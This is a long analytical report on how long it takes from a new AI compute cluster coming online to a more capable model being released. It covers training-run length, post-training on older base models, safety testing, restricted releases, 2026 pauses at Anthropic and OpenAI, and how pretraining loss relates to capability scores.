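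Training can still take longer than planned. Llama 3.1 405B should have needed at most 75 days, including interruptions, but Epoch AI lists 89, perhaps because Meta used fewer chips for part of the run. The formula gives a useful lower limit, but forecasters should usually add several weeks to it.

### Why developers don't train for longer

A developer could get a stronger model from the same cluster by training for a year. One argument against doing so is that chips and methods improve in the meantime, so a competitor who starts later can catch up. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turned this into a simple model in 2022. A developer must finish by a fixed date T, can choose the starting date S, and buys chips on the day training begins. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at rate g. The total computing the developer gets per dollar is then

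F = (T − S) × H(S), where H(S) = H0 × e^(gS)

Starting earlier leaves more time to train, while starting later buys better chips. The two effects balance when the derivative of F with respect to S is zero, which gives

T − S = 1/g

With hardware progress alone, Epoch AI estimated g at 0.281 a year, so the best training length was about three and a half years. Including the rapid growth in training budgets raised g to 1.31 and cut the best length to about nine months. A later estimate that also included better algorithms cut it to 5.4 months.

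Epoch AI has since updated the estimate. In its main case, algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware improves 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40. The longest worthwhile run is then 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2. The update leaves out rising budgets because Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run and so don't need to wait for them. The result depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit falls below six months.

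The optimum is also fairly flat. With g at 1.40, a one-year run gets only about 6% less effective compute than an 8.6-month run, an 18-month run gets 30% less, and a three-month run gets 33% less. The argument can therefore explain why nobody trains a language model for two years, but not why so many developers stop after three months.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a study from a 2023 mentoring program with Epoch AI, tested whether developers plan in this way. It gathered 95 runs of known length. The longest lasted six months, which ruled out the 5.4-month limit but was consistent with the others. The average run used a GPU that was two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. Developers who were delaying their runs to get better hardware should have been using more recent chips. Longer runs also didn't tend to use worse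 hardware than shorter ones, though they should have if developers were trading hardware quality against run length.

The study also gives reasons why the trade-off is weaker than the model assumes. New chips come out every one to two years, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually start with the same chips. The developer can also keep using the chips after the run, so one AI model doesn't have to justify the whole purchase. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that hardware and software progress was too unpredictable to plan around.

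The study is convincing evidence about past practice in general but weaker evidence about frontier models. Even its subset of large runs started at 10^20 FLOP, less than a 200,000th of GPT-4's training compute. Many of the runs came from groups that used whatever chips they had, whereas the leading developers now fill new sites with the latest generation of chips. The study also didn't disprove the upper limit, and suggested about six months as a rough limit for runs before 2030.

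An Epoch AI researcher who replied to *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* still defended a limit of around a year, but thought that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later. This explanation fits three-month runs better than the theory behind the one-year limit does, because a competitor's release can make a model look dated long before new chips make the run inefficient.

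Developers face a similar choice about when to begin if a site opens in stages. Suppose that SpaceXAI had wanted a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP and that each phase of Colossus 2 had been fully usable from the start date Epoch AI gives for it. On the first 278,000 H100-equivalents, the run would have taken 156 days. Waiting for the site to reach 1.11 million would have cut the run to 39 days, but the wait would have been 239 days, so the model would have finished training 278 days after the site first opened. Waiting would have led to an earlier finish only if the run needed more than about 3 × 10^27 FLOP and SpaceXAI couldn't have added the new chips partway through.

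Epoch AI calculates that if runs did lengthen by 1.4-fold a year, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Known run lengths have been steady since GPT-4, so about three months remains the better assumption for a new base model. Four or five months would not be surprising for a developer with a new site and a very large model.

### Post-training on an old base

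Post-training once added little to training time. Epoch AI says that pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. If post-training takes 5% as much compute as a 90-day pretraining run and uses the same chips as efficiently, it adds four and a half days. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the share at around 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models. They think Google used a smaller share for Gemini 2.5 Pro before its launch and a somewhat larger one for Gemini 3.

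Post-training takes more calendar time than these shares suggest. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a program or a person can grade, and developers have to build most of these tasks. One automated method, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. For tasks in fields such as medicine and finance, developers hire experts on contracts that typically last at least three months. The model also needs more attempts at harder tasks before it learns anything, which slows training further.

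Much of this work doesn't need the new cluster. A developer can collect tasks during construction and reuse them for later models. It can also start reinforcement learning as soon as the cluster is ready if it already has a good base model.

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI repeatedly reused the base model of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, first for its reasoning models o1 and o3 and then for the GPT-5 series. For 18 months, they say, all the gains in OpenAI's flagship models came from post-training. This is an outside account, but it is consistent with The Next Web's report that OpenAI trained no new base model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Other companies relied less on reuse, and Kourabi and Patel credit larger pretraining runs with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google.

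When a model is built on an older base model, the cluster that pretrained the base may be much older than the one that finished the training. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about 19 months after GPT-4o, so if the two share a base, the lag between the pretraining cluster coming online and GPT-5.2's release is more than 19 months. GPT-5.2's training also used some GB200s. If any of those were at Abilene, the lag from that site's opening is at most 96 days. Neither figure measures how long OpenAI would take to train a new base model on a new cluster and release it.

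The order in which a developer runs work on a cluster also affects the lag. In a hypothetical example, a cluster opens on day 0 and can support a large training run from day 45. Pretraining takes 90 days, post-training 60, and testing and release 30.

| How the developer uses the cluster | Release of the model on the old base | Release of the model on the new base |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrains a new base immediately | None | Day 225 |
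| Post-trains the old base and stops there | Day 135 | None |
| Post-trains the old base, then pretrains a new one | Day 135 | Day 285 |

All three cases have the same hardware and the same time for each stage of training, yet the first release comes on day 135 or day 225. In the last case, a forecaster who stopped watching at day 135 would record a short lag and might conclude that the cluster had added little capability. The larger gain would come five months later, from a model the forecaster might match to a newer cluster.

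Grok 4, which xAI built on Grok 3, is the clearest example of how reusing an earlier model can shorten the lag. A developer can also improve an old base model without a new cluster, using hardware it has owned for years, as Anthropic may have done with Fable 5.2.

### One site, many jobs

The worked cases also assume that a whole site is used for one run, which is rare. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research, including tests of how well methods work as models get larger.

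If 300,000 H100-equivalents were divided the same way, the run of 10^26 FLOP would get about 30,000 of them and take about 97 days instead of ten. The true time could be anywhere between the two, because a developer may run its experiments at older sites and reserve the largest one for final runs, which need fast connections. Epoch AI's figure also covers only one company in one year.

A single training run may use only part of a large site. Muse Wonder's failure rate suggests that its pretraining took about 47,000 GPUs, which would be just over a quarter of the capacity at Prometheus for most of the period when Meta could have trained the model. Musk says Colossus 2 was training seven models at once even before Anthropic began to share it.

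A training run of 10^26 FLOP is larger than most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude releases needed. Anthropic could have completed one in 90 days on about 32,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of New Carlisle's first phase, or in under ten days on the whole phase. Satellite images can't show which it did, because the cooling equipment would look the same.

Serving customers uses much of the remaining capacity, but not most of it at Anthropic. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving Claude users. These are company-wide costs, so an individual site could have a very different mix.

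Anthropic gave more detail in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that safety research took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. For the part of that work led by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers the estimate conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability.

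A 6% share has little effect on the length of a run. If Anthropic spread all of that compute proportionally across its other research, a 90-day run would finish about five days sooner. The published figures don't separate final training runs from experiments, which an outsider would need to estimate how long a Claude model takes to train. They also cover only one week, and a company's use of its chips can change sharply when a large run starts or ends.

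Anthropic also raised the possibility of reserving compute for safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If safety's share rose from 6% to 30% and every other use shrank in proportion, a 90-day training run would take about 121 days on the same chips.

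## Testing, restricted release and deliberate pauses

After training a model, a developer has to test it, build safeguards, find enough hardware to run it for customers and choose a launch date. xAI took about six weeks to do all this and post-train Grok 3, while OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI paused parts of their work for safety reasons, and outsiders could not have predicted these pauses from the size of a cluster.

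### Testing and safeguards

Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities as well as for quality. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes one such test, a threat simulation. To study biological weapons, for example, evaluators ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps in an attack. Only some of the novices can use the model. If 10% succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate. A study like this takes longer than an automated benchmark because people have to do the work.

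Some developers have published frameworks listing the abilities that would make a model too risky without strong safeguards. If a model turns out not to have these abilities, the developer can launch it quickly. Otherwise, the launch has to wait until the safeguards work well enough, and even the developer may not know how long that will take.

Claude Sonnet 5 was an easy model to release widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that it was much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than the company's current Opus models, which are larger. Anthropic released it to free and paying users on the day of the announcement, 30 June 2026.

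### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic handled its strongest models more cautiously. Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, was much better at hacking than its predecessors, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had tested the model beforehand. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

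The general release came 40 to 69 days after the restricted one, depending on which day in April the restricted release happened. The two models have the same pretraining loss in Anthropic's published chart, which suggests that they share a base model. If they do, Anthropic had finished pretraining it by April, and a lag measured to Fable 5's release includes six to ten weeks when selected organizations already had a model built on the same base.

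A developer can release the same model in restricted and public versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two September models differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only approved users can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Anthropic has also kept some models entirely internal. Of the three unreleased models in its chart, the August one was at least 95 days old by 4 December, the September one at least 65 and the November one at least four. These ages are approximate because the months in the chart may not all refer to the same kind of event. According to 机器之心, the chart lists Fable 5.1 under August, although it was released on 1 September.

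The August model is not necessarily delayed. It scores lower than Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal capability index, so the company may have no reason to release it. The other two models score higher. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that the strongest of the three could be a candidate for a "Fable 5.5", with a new base model that benefits from recent improvements in training methods.

Anthropic had disclosed an unreleased model before it published the chart. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's latest risk report described an internal "Model 2", stronger than Claude Mythos 5, which had launched alongside Fable 5. Model 2 could be the August model in the chart. It could also be the model that Anthropic released two weeks later as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which case the public waited only briefly.

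### From training cutoff to release

Outsiders rarely know when training ended, but many developers publish a training cutoff, the date of the most recent data a model learned from. Jozefiak (2026), in *How stale is your AI?*, lists cutoffs and release dates for current models, with a link to the developer's own document for each. Anthropic's launch posts agree with the release date listed for Sonnet 5 and the release month for Fable 5.1. Where the developer gives only the month of the cutoff, the gap is a range:

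| Model | Training cutoff | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 54–84 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63–92 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 143 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 150–180 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 1 February 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 192 days |
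| Llama 4 | August 2024 | 5 April 2025 | 217–247 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 384–414 days |

A model can't finish training before the date of its newest data, so the gap between its data cutoff and its release sets an upper limit on the time from the end of training to release. This limit is informative for Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic finished training, completed the final tests and launched the model within 12 weeks of the cutoff. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the limit is more than a year, which gives almost no information about how long Google spent on testing.

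A model's data cutoff is a poor marker for the end of training because developers collect and clean their data before a long run begins. Llama 4's cutoff was August 2024, but Zuckerberg said on 30 October that Meta was still training the Llama 4 models, so training ended at least 60 days after the cutoff. The delay may have been longer for GPT-5.5. Nesov gives its cutoff as 1 December 2025, 143 days before its release. If Altman meant this model when he described training at Abilene on 11 March, at least 100 of those days passed before training ended.

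Models built on an older base can also inherit its cutoff. Nesov lists a cutoff of 31 August 2025 for both GPT-5.2 (released in December) and GPT-5.3-Codex (released in early February). The gap between cutoff and release was three to four months for the first and more than five for the second, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI tested the second for longer. An old base or dataset is also a more likely explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap than a year of testing. Some developers add recent data late in training, which shortens the gap even if pretraining began long before.

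The gap is also a poor guide to caution. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less capable of cyberattacks than its Opus models, yet Sonnet 5's gap is about twice as long as Opus 5's. If testing for dangerous abilities took up most of the gap, Opus 5 should have the longer one. Forecasters can use the cutoff to rule out a very long final stage, but not to estimate its length.

### Waiting for hardware to serve the model

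Nesov argues that a shortage of suitable serving hardware has limited the size of the models companies can release, because very large models need chips that share a lot of memory over very fast links.

If each parameter takes one byte, a model with six trillion parameters needs six terabytes of memory for the parameters alone. Nesov puts the memory of an older Nvidia server at 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, so the model would have to be split across five to ten servers with slower links between them, and each answer would take longer or cost more. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes, enough for the whole model and the working memory for users' conversations. A popular service needs many such racks, and Nesov estimated that a leading developer would need many hundreds of megawatts of suitable systems for models with several trillion parameters.

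Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Nesov thought these could serve very large models about a year before Nvidia's racks were plentiful enough. This would give Google and Anthropic, which uses Amazon's chips, an advantage over OpenAI, which has depended mostly on Nvidia. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, he suggested that OpenAI might train a Mythos-scale model by the end of the year and release it once the company had enough of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks to offer it at a reasonable price.

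The releases broadly fit this prediction. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra 86 days later. Nesov thinks both have 10 to 20 trillion parameters, but neither company has published its model's size, so this is a weak test. OpenAI might simply have started training later.

Anthropic's timing is also ambiguous. It gained access to chips at the Colossus sites in May, between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5. The extra capacity may have made a general release possible, directly or by freeing other hardware. But Anthropic also needed time to build safeguards, which would explain the same two-month gap. A hardware shortage can't be the main reason that Mythos 5.1 remains restricted, because Anthropic serves the same model to everyone as Fable 5.1. Anthropic estimates that Fable 5.1 costs 25% less than Fable 5 for typical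 workloads. This would fit lower serving costs, but companies can cut prices for other reasons.

xAI had still not released Grok 5 eleven months after the date by which Nesov thought the company would have enough hardware to serve a model of that size to everyone. Something other than a lack of hardware must therefore account for most of that delay.

Serving hardware probably affects the lag more by influencing which models developers train than by delaying the release of finished ones. A company that expects new racks in 2027 can plan to have a larger model ready when they arrive. Nesov thinks Anthropic's next pretraining run is an example, which would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP and produce a model larger than Fable.

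### The pauses of 2026

Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had postponed that run. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

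If the cluster was ready in November, the decision adds at least 42 days to the wait before pretraining, about a sixth of the 243-day median lag for the confirmed cases with released models. If pretraining takes the usual three months, the base model would be finished around April 2027. The delay could also slow later stages. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to safety work. Its current products are unaffected.

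Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no fixed end, so it could add more time to the final stage than the training delay adds to the wait before pretraining. It may explain why the September and November models are still internal. But the September model was already at least two months old when Amodei announced the pause, so either Anthropic had adopted the policy earlier or something else caused the first part of the wait.

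A third measure restricts Anthropic's internal use of new models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future AI more capable. Anthropic describes this as an experiment. The rule doesn't delay the model's public release, though it could slow work on later models. Häggström considers the wait far too short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total.

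OpenAI's pause was shorter and followed a security incident during training. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the pause covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models. An 11-day pause would be hard to detect in a lag of many months. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), published on 24 October, reports that OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October, so outsiders could not have used it as a signal at the time.

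By early September, Anthropic had already made temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Ad hoc pauses are also hard to forecast, because there are too few cases to estimate how often they will happen.

### How much a pause delays dangerous capabilities

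The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this figure.

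The estimate is low because, in the model behind it, research continues while the training run is on hold. As an invented example, suppose the postponed AI model would make research 7% faster. Over 42 days without it, the company would lose about three days of research at its normal pace (42 × 0.07 = 2.9). With the new model, it would make up the loss in slightly less than three days.

How much a six-week delay to one training run postpones dangerous capabilities depends on where those capabilities come from. If they come mainly from research over several generations of models, the delay matters little. If the postponed model would itself be dangerous because of its size, the delay would postpone those capabilities by most of the six weeks. In either case, the public could still receive that model six weeks late, so forecasters should not use the two-to-three-day estimate to predict its release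 date.

Waiting before every new model enters research has a larger effect, because the delays accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, while Lifland considered two earlier milestones:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
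| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
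| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

In his figures for the waiting periods, Lifland assumes that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, though Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays stay fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

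These results all come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and the uncertainty around each median is wide. Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

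### Models in use before release

The public release date is a good measure of when customers get a new capability, but a company can start to benefit from it months earlier. Kaplan identifies the internal model with the lowest loss, from November, as the most capable that Anthropic has deployed internally. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, according to its loss chart.

The difference between first internal use and release is important if the model speeds up research. Suppose a cluster comes online on day 0 and the developer finishes training a model on day 200. Its researchers start using the model on day 214, after a 14-day wait. If testing, safeguards and a hold on releases delay the release until day 320, the measured lag is 320 days, but researchers have already had the model's help in developing its successors for 106 of those days. If the developer never releases the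 model, there is no lag to measure, even though the cluster has affected AI progress.

Outsiders have little evidence of how large this effect is. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to study it, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably sped up about twofold, with wide uncertainty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

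In September, Anthropic proposed three measures to help outsiders follow work inside AI companies: the share of research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. IT之家 reported that Claude was already leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. None of the three measures shows when a new model goes into internal use.

Amodei wants legislation that would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally. If companies had to publish the dates of these assessments, outsiders would know when a training run started and when the company began to use the model. They could then measure the time from a cluster's opening to a model's first internal use, even for models that are never released to the public.

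## Whether a larger cluster yields a more capable model

Forecasters who watch clusters to predict capability assume that more hardware produces better models. There is strong evidence that more training compute produces a better base model, but much weaker evidence that a company with a large cluster will use it for a large training run, or that the company with the best base model will release the most capable product.

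### From compute to pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. Labs often report it as log-perplexity. OpenAI's GPT-4 has a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on the company's test data. If the logarithm is natural, its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 (e^0.91) equally likely tokens.

Loss falls with training compute along a fairly regular curve, which researchers usually describe with a formula like this:

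loss = L + a × C^(−b)

A model's loss can be estimated as L + aC^(−b), where C is the training compute, L is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. As an invented example, suppose a model has a loss of 0.90, with L = 0.50 and b = 0.1. Ten times as much compute would cut the loss to about 0.82, and another tenfold increase would cut it to about 0.75. Doubling the compute would remove only about 7% of the loss above L.

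Developers such as Marin rely on this regularity when they plan large runs, and Kaplan says loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The most direct reason to expect better models from larger clusters is that they provide more training compute. Most large runs last about three months, so a developer that uses its whole cluster for one run gets compute roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

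Large gains in ability can accompany small reductions in loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But the formula predicts loss, not abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

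### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's progress in early 2026 is the best recent evidence that scale matters. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says one possible explanation is an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger.

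A model five times larger needs five times as much compute to train on the same data, or 25 times as much if the data grows in proportion. A model's price is only weak evidence of its size, because it also depends on profit margins and the supply of chips.

Nesov also thinks Mythos and Fable had larger pretraining runs than most of Anthropic's Opus models. In his reply to backslashN, he uses a working figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guesses that several Opus models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has not confirmed either number.

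A larger run should produce a one-time jump in capability. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer dprkay replotted Anthropic's capability scores and found that they fit a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Extra compute could explain the jump, but the steeper trend needs a continuing cause. The writer suggests that Anthropic's researchers were working faster because they could use Mythos.

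Even if Nesov is right about Fable, the run didn't require one of the largest clusters. At the 40% utilization used earlier, about 96,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the first phase at New Carlisle, could complete 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Someone who saw that campus open could have concluded that a run of this size was possible, but not that Anthropic would do one.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

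McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that many had taken considerably less and that outsiders often overestimate the figure. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times as much as any of these Claude models.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to algorithmic progress, 机器之心 reported. He considers total training compute a much worse guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. He says a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP and without limiting the speed of its research. California and New York use the same number to define frontier models in their AI laws, so the laws could miss some of the most capable models.

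Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" Claude models, so Mythos and Fable could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. This is a fair reading, so Anthropic's strongest models may still have needed its largest runs.

The disclosure also showed how uncertain outside estimates are. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He now thinks 25,000 is more likely. He had inferred the original figure partly from prices and likely profit margins, and he had to change several assumptions at once to fit the new information.

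### Loss and capability scores

To compare loss with ability, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them, so an average of the raw scores would be misleading. Ho and colleagues instead estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together:

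expected score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50% on it. The slope describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

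Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The losses of the two companies aren't comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Comparisons within each company are more useful:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
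|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rise by more than 10 points. OpenAI's scores rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. Pretraining loss can't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, because that stage comes after pretraining.

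GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Ho and colleagues also found that o3 scored higher on their own scale, at 2.51 compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about nine months of progress. OpenAI released the two models only 48 days apart.

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, a reasonable gain from a much larger base model, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra pretraining was useless. But OpenAI got an even larger gain by applying reinforcement learning to an older base model. A forecaster who ranked the models by training compute would have been right to put GPT-4.5 above GPT-4o, but wrong to put it above the model trained with reinforcement learning.

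Loss and capability have moved together more closely in Anthropic's 2026 models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

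All but one reduction in loss comes with a higher score. This supports Kaplan's view that loss is good for forecasting, at least when a company applies similar post-training to all its models. The pattern doesn't show that the lower losses came from larger clusters.

Opus 5.5 has a smaller base model than those in the Fable line, but about three months after Fable 5, it had a lower loss than Fable 5 and scored 7.5 points higher. Fable 5.2 is only two points ahead of Opus 5.5. The larger model still has an advantage when both use recent methods, but in this case a few months of better methods made more difference than size.

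### OpenAI's flat years and sudden improvement

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve on 22 November 2026 because he wants developers to agree on safety standards based partly on loss. The curve begins with GPT-3.5, at about 0.99. GPT-4 reached 0.91 in early 2023, and o3 was only slightly lower two years later. The loss then fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an internal model in November 2026.

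In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the acceleration is roughly four to ten times.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents the curve as evidence that pretraining continues to produce gains. The curve is also evidence that a company's hardware can grow for years without producing much better base models. The clusters available to AI developers grew much larger between GPT-4 and o3, but the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed, except for an improvement with GPT-4.5.

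The forum writer gw (2026) offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't require a sudden discovery. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied the research that had accumulated. By then it also had much more computing capacity than its earlier runs used, so it could increase the scale several times in quick succession. Brockman described Spud, the base for GPT-5.5, as the result of two years of research. The writer presents the overall explanation as the one that others need to disprove, not as an established fact.

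If that account is right, the delay between new hardware and better models at OpenAI was partly the time it took to solve problems, which nobody outside the company could have measured by watching construction. Hardware alone also does not easily explain the first confirmed Abilene model, GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz notes that it had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which came out more than a year earlier. The larger reduction in loss came with later models.

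The size of the acceleration depends on the quality of OpenAI's measurements. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, the chart would understate progress at that point. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it's possible because the test set is small.

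The ECI did not accelerate as sharply as OpenAI's loss in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model with a weaker base may partly compensate by using those tokens well. A large improvement in loss could then produce a smaller improvement in benchmark scores.

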